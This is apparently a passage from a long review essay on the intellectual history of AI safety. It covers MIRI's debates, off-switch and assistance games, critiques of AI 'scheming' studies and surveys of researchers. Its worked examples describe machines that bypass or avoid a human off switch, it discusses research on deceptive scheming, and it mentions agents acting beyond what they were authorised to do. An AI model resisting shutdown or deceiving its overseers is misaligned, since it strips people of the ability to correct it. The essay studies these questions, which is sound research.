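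MIRI also published a series of debates with its critics. Yudkowsky responded live to Christiano's 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress, and the two then discussed it directly (MIRI, 2021). According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Richard Ngo, another participant, questioned whether recursive self-improvement and consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) were as useful for describing real systems as Yudkowsky believed. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* was the last debate in the series (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022).

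### Evolution, rockets and rewards

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, wrote a long reply to a 2023 podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had warned that training an AI to score well might give it goals that match its trainers' wishes only under training conditions. He compared this to evolution, where natural selection favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

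Pope answered that evolution could not have rewarded people for caring about their genetic success, because early humans had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn about human values from large amounts of text, so their trainers can reinforce values the models already represent. Evolution also acted indirectly, by selecting genes that influence how brains learn, while developers adjust the model itself.

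This is a good objection to the analogy, but it leaves open what training reinforces. A system can represent human values accurately and still have other goals, like the AI in Yudkowsky's smile example, which also understood happiness. Pope's argument shows only that trainers have an opportunity evolution lacked.

Yudkowsky and Pope also disagreed about which engineering experience was relevant. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to think like computer security specialists, who assume that somebody will find any weakness. Pope replied that a model in training is not an enemy looking for a way in. He also argued that a neural network often still works after engineers replace one of its components, while a similar change to a rocket would be disastrous. A reader objected that deliberately replacing a part differs from making random changes, and that rockets also have plenty of replaceable parts.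 Others asked what would happen if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for bad behaviour.

Another reader suspected that Pope was defending machine learning as it existed, while Yudkowsky was worried about systems that would behave very differently. That would explain why each found the other's examples irrelevant. But Pope expected future advances to work with current alignment methods, as most earlier ones had, so the two also disagreed about the future.

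### MIRI changes course

In 2016 Jessica Taylor started a second research programme at MIRI, more closely tied to machine learning, and the institute gradually gave less attention to its original programme, highly reliable agent design. By 2024 it had turned towards policy and public outreach. A reader of the announcement by MIRI (2024) welcomed the change, but wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment would have the right skills for it. MIRI could adopt the new strategy without accepting its critics' view of prosaic alignment, because someone who thinks the technical problem is too hard to solve in time has good reason to ask governments to slow AI down.

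Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports each side. Neural networks became highly capable without the theory MIRI had wanted first. Laboratories also report progress in reducing alignment failures, including the August 2026 study in which AI agents found ways to reduce ten faults in smaller models. But agents have also acted beyond what their developers authorised. Machine-learning researchers can reply that these incidents are the early warnings Shah expected, and that developers can study them and respond. To MIRI's side, the same incidents suggest that capable systems pursue goals in ways their makers did not foresee, and success on tests is weak evidence about far more powerful systems. The evidence counts heavily against Yudkowsky's 2013 remark about neural networks and in favour of his worry that developers would use systems they didn't understand. It does not yet show whether current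 methods will work on systems much more capable than people.

### Shared tools and different conclusions

Researchers' tools help to explain why Steinhardt offered a checked input where Yudkowsky wanted a change in preferences, and why researchers trained on approximate methods saw less need for a complete theory. They explain much less about how worried people were. Steinhardt and Amodei took similar positions in 2013, although Steinhardt was trained in computer science and Amodei had come from biophysics. Hanson arrived at much of the same scepticism through economics. Hubinger worked at MIRI and still thought prosaic alignment was possible.

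Christiano is the hardest case for the idea that tools determine beliefs. In 2013 he was doing mathematical logic with MIRI. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his collaborators partly avoided this limit by letting a system reason about its own probabilities while knowing them only approximately. In the transcript from MIRI, Yudkowsky called Christiano's interpretation that the limit came from demanding infinite precision very intriguing. Tolerance for small errors was therefore part of MIRI's own mathematics, and Christiano became the leading advocate of prosaic alignment despite having worked on that mathematics.

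Shah's account of why he, Gleave and Christiano took up machine learning also suggests that researchers' beliefs can determine which tools they use. The record is consistent with influence in both directions, where tools mainly affected which problems looked worth solving and which solutions looked natural. The question of a sudden jump mattered most to how worried Yudkowsky and Shah were, but neither man's answer came from his training.

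## Views brought in from other disciplines

Most people who argued over MIRI's programme were logicians or machine-learning researchers. Decision theorists, learning theorists and psychologists have also brought their methods into AI safety. In each case, one can ask whether the newcomers saw something that people in the field had missed, and whether anyone took it up.

### Russell's uncertain machine

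Stuart Russell thought the problem was how AI researchers had defined their field. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" in which people build systems to optimize a fixed, known objective. Russell expects this model to become untenable in the real world because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for a replacement, taken from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

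The mathematical form of this idea is the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a person and a machine to study Omohundro's worry that a machine would resist being switched off. The machine is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the machine off.

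Russell's example is a personal assistant that could book Alice into an expensive hotel. The assistant treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant leaves its off switch alone and waits for Alice to decide, she rejects the booking when its value is negative, which happens 40 percent of the time. She approves it the other 60 percent of the time, when it is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because Alice can prevent the bad bookings.

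Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had earlier tried to solve the problem by adjusting an agent's goals, but had at best made it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Yudkowsky had already suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added the idea that uncertainty about those values could itself give a machine a reason to accept correction.

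The result weakens if people make mistakes. Suppose Alice makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε, or 18 − 26ε, which is less than 10 once she is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time. A more confident assistant tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it thinks the value lies between −5 and 25, the average is still 10, but it will bypass Alice if she is wrong more than about 4 percent of the time.

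Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Sometimes the machine ought to ignore the person. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

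### Errors in the machine's model

Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, objected that the theorem assumes the machine's beliefs about the person are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), he imagines a machine that can take a safe path worth 1 point or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, however, a programmer's mistake makes the machine calculate 2 + 52θ. It then values the risky path at 2 or 54. Because carrying on looks better for either value of θ, it takes the risky path even if the person orders it to shut down.

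The faulty formula coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases. Those cases lower the person's average score by 2.5 points, and the most anyone can win is 2, so the person would do better not to use the machine. If programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe path and shut down a machine that disobeys. This earns 0.9 points on average. But Carey found that a faulty machine would avoid the button if it could find another route. He wanted safety to depend on one small, carefully checked component rather than on the machine's whole model of what people value.

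This objection seems serious, because people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong. But uncertainty can still be useful, since a machine can have both a hard-coded switch and a reason not to disable it.

Researchers also disagreed about whether a machine should ever overrule a person. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and other members of Russell's group showed that when people make mistakes, a machine that infers what they want can serve them better than one that obeys every order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such disobedience was desirable or a flaw. A workshop linked to MIRI led to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extended the game to cover any pattern of human error.

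Researchers at Russell's centre later found a problem that arises even when the person is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a machine that helps a person delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version its code was written for. Code written for version 1.0 is worth 3 points on that version and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code written for version 2.0 is worth 5 points on that version and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. All four combinations are equally likely.

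If the machine always asks first, the person's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. If the machine instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The person is better off by the game's own measure, but can no longer stop the machine in half of all cases. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the machine ask less often.

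For years researchers tested assistance games only on tiny problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible plans the person has in mind. A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. Their own method, which predicts the person's actions separately from choosing the assistant's, worked better. With a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 percent. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

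Laidlaw and colleagues say that an accurate model of the person is essential, which was also Carey's concern. They built theirs by copying real players' behaviour. An accurate model is much easier to make for house-building than for human values in general. Developers still mostly train assistants on human ratings.

### Kosoy's demand for guarantees

A real agent's model of the world is always incomplete, because the world is larger than the agent. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, wants a mathematical theory of agents that accounts for this. In an interview with Petillo for the series *Guardians of Alignment*, she said that experiments alone cannot show how a system will behave outside the conditions researchers tried, because a trend can hold for years and then break. Developers can fix ordinary faults by trial and error, but not a fault that kills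 everyone.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda draws on learning theory, which studies how much data an algorithm needs before it can be relied on, and what no algorithm can learn efficiently. She begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it assumes the world is simpler than the agent.

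Her replacement for ordinary probability, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent keep a range of probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 70 percent of the time. A ticket that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar on heads would lose 10 cents on average in the worst case, so the agent declines it. An agent that settled on the middle figure, 55 percent, would buy the ticket.

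One of Kosoy's results concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent facing a very good predictor. One box holds $1,000. Another holds $1 million, but only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. Agents who take both leave with $1,000, even though taking both seems better because the money is already in place. The predictor works by simulating the agent, so the agent can't simulate the predictor without circularity. Kosoy told Petillo that her theory leads to the best choice in such problems.

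Petillo put the opposing view to Kosoy, that researchers should study the systems people actually use and build theories from the data. Kosoy accepts that experiments are necessary, but thinks theory has fallen behind them. She concedes that nobody has a good mathematical account of deep learning, the method behind current AI. Theorists can prove that some learning problems are infeasible for neural networks, but the networks do well on many real ones. Real data must have some structure that makes this possible, and theorists have not yet described it. She hopes that a future account of deep learning will connect with her theory, or that researchers will use her theory to design safer algorithms directly.

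Kosoy's case therefore depends heavily on how much time is left. She told Petillo that she expected several decades before AI became an existential danger, while MIRI turned to policy because it expected far less time. If Irving is right that superintelligence is probably two or three years away, her theory is unlikely to be ready. Kosoy answers that slowing AI down only provides more time, which somebody has to use to work out what a safe system would be.

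Her career also doesn't fully fit the claim that tools determine beliefs. She spent years in industry writing computer-vision algorithms, which are as approximate as Irving's graphics programs, yet she wants proofs. Her mathematics affected what persuaded her more than what she concluded. She had read Yudkowsky, but the idea that an AI need not share human values convinced her only once she could write values as a function and an agent as something that maximizes it. She then held much the same view as Bostrom.

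### Experiments on the people who judge

In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who worked with him at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They pointed out that many alignment methods train a system on people's answers to questions. If people answer badly because they are biased, tired or confused, the system learns their mistakes, and better machine learning won't correct them.

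Irving and Askell proposed experiments without machine learning. In a test of debate, for example, people would play the two AI debaters as well as the judge. Researchers could then find weaknesses in the method before AI systems were good enough to use it. The main objection is that a method that works with human debaters might fail with a much cleverer machine. A failure with human debaters is more informative than a success, because there is little reason to expect stronger debaters to remove it.

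Barnes's experiments at OpenAI were of this kind. They changed the research, because Brown-Cohen and Irving's later theory tries to solve the problem they exposed. Researchers at New York University later tested debates about long texts that the judges had not read. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard questions. The following year Michael and colleagues let debaters argue at greater length, and judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

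### Lessons from the study of apes

Psychologists have also questioned how AI safety researchers run their experiments. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute that examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

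Research on teaching apes sign language seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what Nim did. He found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs, and that Nim's longer strings were mostly repeated requests for food or play. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

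Summerfield and colleagues think the scheming studies have similar faults:

- Many claims depend on anecdotes. In one famous case, people who retold the story left out that a researcher had suggested the crucial step and carried out part of the task. As far as the team could tell, none of the main papers they cited as evidence of scheming had gone through peer review.
- Many studies lack a hypothesis or a proper control. Some compare a model's behaviour with perfection, although random error alone would make it fall short. Others instruct a model to misbehave and find that it does, which may show only that it follows instructions.
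- Researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. They often give a model two conflicting goals inside a menacing story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anybody.
- Researchers write that models "know", "pretend" or "understand", when simpler explanations may be enough. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't thereby show any wish to hurt people offstage.

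They also praise good practice in the field, including the release of data and code and the strong control condition in one of the studies they criticise. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future systems.

Summerfield and colleagues address the monoculture question most directly when they write that the papers come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They warn of groupthink and of a tendency to interpret ambiguous behaviour as sinister. They are describing shared beliefs as well as shared institutions. If they are right, ten papers that find scheming are weaker evidence than ten papers by unconnected groups would be, just as averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. But they give no count of the overlap, and their own evidence is a single historical comparison with a research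 programme that failed. A fairer test would include programmes that also began with anecdotes but later proved right.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and accepted many of its points about anecdotes and controls. He argued that controls are essential for showing how often a model tends to misbehave, but less so for showing that it can. He thought they matter least for testing a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules, since one genuine counterexample disproves it. He rejected the criticism of mental language, arguing that if a model plays a character, words like "believes" describe the character, which is what users deal with. Another commenter added that nobody can define deception without referring to what the deceiver believes.

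The point about counterexamples is correct, but readers often wrongly take a counterexample as evidence of how common the behaviour is. The two sides are closer on language than they seem, because Summerfield and colleagues also define deception by what the deceiver privately represents. They ask researchers to establish what is represented by experiment before using the word.

They also consider the objection that a catastrophic danger justifies accepting weaker evidence. They reply that letting the stakes influence how people read the evidence encourages groupthink. This is fair, but the stakes can still properly influence what people do. A company can take precautions against a danger it thinks has a 5 percent chance of being real without pretending the chance is 50 percent.

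*Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that some of the researchers who ran these experiments have criticised the methods. It distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and recommends monitoring real incidents as well as running laboratory tests. *Position* (2026) extends the comparison with animal research to the technical stages of such studies, and reports that similar methods for detecting deception can give inconsistent results.

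Summerfield's team trained outside AI safety but worked in it, and Irving commented on their draft. As with Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments, the objection came from people who knew the work well, but Summerfield's team recognised the problem from another science.

### Recruiting by discipline

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to attract researchers from other disciplines. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Its agenda lists open problems by academic field, including computational complexity, game theory, learning theory, cryptography and cognitive science, alongside machine-learning subjects such as interpretability. In February 2026 the institute announced the first awards, to about 60 projects in eight countries, and said the fund had grown to £27 million.

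This arrangement lets a cryptographer see which problems might suit cryptographic tools without first reading all of the field's literature. But people already in the field chose the problems, so the fund is more likely to bring new methods than new questions. The first projects are too recent to show whether it has brought either.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run fellowships since 2022 for researchers from fields such as biology, physics and philosophy. Some other training programmes mainly add people to an existing approach. Kosoy, for example, has taught her agenda through MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors.

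One project at PIBBSS produced something new. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, used computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much an observer must remember to predict a process. They trained a small language model on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal pattern, and in 2024 Shai, Riechers and their colleagues reported finding the same pattern in the model's internal activity. They knew from computational mechanics what to look for. Shai had started the work with another grant, however, so the idea did not originate with the fellowship, although the fellowship supported it.

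Elliott Thornley, a fellow in a 2023 programme for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, has also worked on the off-switch problem. He proposed giving agents incomplete preferences, a concept from decision theory. The block-stacking agent had a reason to protect itself, but Thornley's agent would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. It would still prefer five blocks to four if both came with an early shutdown, so it could do useful work. Thornley and colleagues have since trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly this way. He might well have worked on the problem without the fellowship, and nobody has compared the fellows with similar rejected applicants.

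## What surveys and interviews of researchers show

In 2020, neither Irving nor the forum post's author could say how common researchers like Irving were. A survey of a fair sample could show this, but nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers to sample from. Survey organizers instead post a link where they expect researchers to see it, or write to people who have published relevant papers and hear back from about one in ten.

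### Two views of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. The statements came from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates presented AI experts with the standard arguments for AI risk. Field used a language model to pick out the experts' objections and reworded the main ones. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent of the 1,090 who received the survey answered it.

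The table gives average answers to seven of the statements, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
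| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then looked at which answers went together. People who thought future AIs would be mere tools also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would be enough. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Those who held the first view generally wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research.

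These are clusters of answers, and they don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that those risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

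The three groups' views were closest on self-preservation, one of the classic arguments. About half of all respondents expected such drives to emerge, although most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the field's name for the idea. This is fairly close to the test of outsiders' views that the 2020 post proposed, and it suggests people can find the claim plausible without having studied Bostrom or Omohundro. But the experts were judging a statement Field had written for them, which is much easier than thinking of the danger unprompted, and they may have come across the idea in films or the news.

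The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the respondents who gave their occupation, and Field's percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 answers better than 111, which would mean eight safety researchers. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that one of the eight didn't rate the statements. Most of them had taken part in one fellowship in Cambridge, ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on whether the risks are overstated, the average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. The group would still have differed clearly from the academics, but seven people who mostly shared a fellowship can't represent AI safety researchers in general. Field also reports only the group's averages, not how much its members disagreed, so the survey can't show whether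 their beliefs form a monoculture.

### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked the experts how well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The percentages below are for those who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

- **AI safety:** 33 percent for the alignment problem, 58 percent for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 63 percent for instrumental convergence, and 77 percent for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.
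- **Machine learning:** none for machine-learning algorithms, 2 percent for logistic regression, 43 percent for empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data), and 41 percent for Markov random fields, a way of modelling how many variables depend on one another.

In the table in Field's paper, 21 percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. In total, 37 percent knew at least a little about it, and some of the other 63 percent had heard the term. This doesn't match the abstract, where Field writes that only 21 percent had heard of it.

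People who knew the safety terms were less likely to dismiss the risk. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it.

The data fit other explanations equally well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern could come first. Safety researchers learn these terms for their work, and nearly all of those in the sample rejected the claim about the off switch. Only about 20 to 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so a few safety researchers could account for much of the difference. The correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts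 for about 5 percent of the variation.

The survey included an experiment that could have helped show which came first. Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts: a summary of the alignment problem by Russell, an essay on technological dangers by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but it is weak, because a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature, and only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text.

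Larger samples show the same pattern but also leave its cause uncertain. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* re-examines answers that AI Impacts collected from machine-learning researchers in 2022. Those who had thought more about human-level AI gave higher estimates of the danger and wanted society to put more effort into safety research. Researchers with five years' experience or less also gave higher estimates of the danger, and those who had attended university in North America were more worried than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. Background is clearly correlated with belief here, but a young researcher from North America may also have different friends, employers and reading. Following the same people for several years, or offering places on a course by lottery, would better show what changes their minds.

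### What alignment researchers think their colleagues believe

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 self-described alignment researchers. The three work at AE Studio, a company that pursues approaches to alignment it considers neglected. They recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible participant.

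Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had worked on alignment for two years or more. About 84 percent were men, who outnumbered women by about nine to one, and the remaining respondents may have given another answer or none. About 55 percent called themselves politically progressive to some degree, and four people called themselves conservative. On tests of moral values, nearly everyone gave little weight to tradition and a lot to compassion, but people varied widely in how much they valued individual liberty.

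The alignment researchers surveyed are a narrow group in age, sex and politics, but it isn't obvious how much that affects research on neural networks. Berg and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it has some effect. First, women were slightly more likely than men to want input from other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science or physics. Men outnumbered women nine to one, however, so these differences rest on about a dozen women. Second, Berg and colleagues could predict people's positions on alignment questions better than chance from their scores for personality and values. How much a person valued liberty was the best predictor of their support for pausing AI development. If this holds up in other samples, some disagreements that seem to come from researchers' training may come from their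 temperament.

The respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches. They saw the most promise in evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and tend to do, and in interpretability, which studies how the systems work internally. They considered theoretical work the least promising. More than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

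Berg and colleagues also asked everyone what they thought the community as a whole believed. People predicted the ranking of research directions accurately but got several other things wrong:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but thought that their colleagues did.
- Most thought that alignment research and making AI more capable were compatible goals, but expected the community to see them as opposed.
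- More than 55 percent wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, and they expected less enthusiasm from others.
- They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected others to be.

This fits Garfinkel's suspicion that people had deferred to views they misread. If he was right, a belief could shape the field's work even though few people in it held that belief. For example, someone might avoid proposing a project with a psychologist because they expect colleagues to be unimpressed, even though most of them would welcome it.

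AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the report, suggests how such a misreading might arise. It includes a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, who predicted that their community would rate AI risk among the most promising causes but on average rated global health and animal welfare higher. Funding matched their predictions more closely than their actual ratings, so people may have inferred the community's beliefs from what its largest funders supported.

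The misreading may have been smaller than it looks, partly because of how the company asked about it. People rated their agreement with sentences of the form "I think the community believes X". Someone who is sure that a small majority believes X might mark "strongly agree", which looks like a prediction that nearly everybody strongly believes it. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to predict the whole spread of answers would be more precise.

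The sample may also have been unusual, in which case respondents could have been right about the wider community. One respondent had heard about the survey in a chat group for AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was then in doubt, and wanted to earn the programme the $40. They weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 people who directed a donation, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, more than any other organisation. Some of the 37 may have had no connection with the programme, but its participants were probably over-represented.

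Another reader had abandoned the survey because it was too long, and expected the people who finished it to be mostly junior. The company replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. It also listed the respondents' employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This shows that most respondents did alignment research, but not that they were typical of alignment researchers. Figures from MATS show how much the gender ratio can differ with seniority. In its winter 2023–24 programme, there were four men for every woman among the trainees and twelve men for every woman among the mentors.

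Even with more responses, a survey advertised on LessWrong could not show how common people like Irving are, because academics who came to the field by another route are among the least likely to see the advertisement.

### Seventeen interviews

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a project at the research organisation FAR.AI, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them partly for their varied opinions and backgrounds, and partly because they were senior and he could reach them. He asked how advanced AI might arrive, how it might go wrong, what would help, and what mistakes the field had made.

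McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seven people thought the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time with some improvements, and four thought it would be quite different. The most common disaster scenario was the classic one in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected. Alex Turner, one of the two, argued that language models usually understand what people mean by a short request, unlike the AI in older arguments, which followed instructions literally, like a genie. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 percent, and was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power. Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions once these relied on AI systems that didn't follow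 social rules.

Four people thought a very fast transition was likely and one thought it was unlikely, but they had different speeds in mind. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the dangerous part would take less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected it to take several months to a couple of years.

These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone. If seven people accepted the takeover story, the other ten didn't necessarily reject it. He also asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others. That is a sensible way to find out what they think, but it may make the field look more varied than it is in practice if they defer to others when choosing what to work on.

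Several of the criticisms people made were versions of the monoculture claim. Nine people thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular, for example because it published on its own websites instead of in journals, or ignored what social scientists know about norms and values. Four said there was too little independent thought, and that many people adopted the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, so if those leaders were wrong, the whole movement would be too. Daniel Filan noticed people looking for the officially approved way to get involved.

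This last complaint is more credible because McLean asked only an open question about mistakes, and the four raised the subject themselves. But they were describing other people's thinking, and McLean might have found as many people who saw no such problem in another four interviews. Ole Jorgensen, one of the interviewees, suspected that many people defer without realising it. If so, surveys that ask people for their own opinions won't detect it, because those people will sincerely report borrowed views as their own.

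The largest gap in McLean's interviews is that nobody from MIRI took part. He approached members of its team, but none was available, and he recognised that this was a serious problem because many of the interviewees criticised the institute. The only defence he reports came from Hubinger, who had worked there and said that theory had been the best available option before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on, although he too now preferred experiments. The interviews therefore probably overstate how far the field has turned against theory.

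### Agreement about danger and disagreement about methods

Everyone McLean interviewed took the existential risk at least somewhat seriously. More recently, in February 2026, 59 people in the field who were about to attend a summit on existential risk agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent, so some must have given much higher figures. The summit group is even more selective than McLean's interviewees, since someone who expects AGI in a century has little reason to attend such a meeting.

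There was much less agreement about what to do. Six of McLean's interviewees favoured mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and two spoke against it. Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception by an AI. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more work on testing models from the outside. Cotra thought such testing might provide most of what was needed, and sooner than interpretability would.

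In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) measured such disagreements for a much longer list of topics. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about, and 53 did. Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

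O'Brien and colleagues used the variance of the ratings to measure how much people disagreed. On a five-point scale, ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, the variance is about 4.

| Research area | People rating it | Average importance | Variance, importance and tractability combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 0.29 |
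| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14–15 | 4.14 | 0.45 |
| Data-centre security | 7 | 4.14 | 2.21 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside networks | 6–7 | 3.43 | 2.56 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 2.80 |

Nearly all the specialists thought that detecting hidden capabilities was important and that money would help. They were sharply divided over verifiable architectures, and their ratings were more spread out than if they had used every point on the scale equally. The average of 3.92 must therefore combine many high ratings with some very low ones. The few specialists who rated the analysis of features and circuits disagreed almost as much, even though it is a central part of interpretability, one of the two approaches that Berg and colleagues' respondents liked best.

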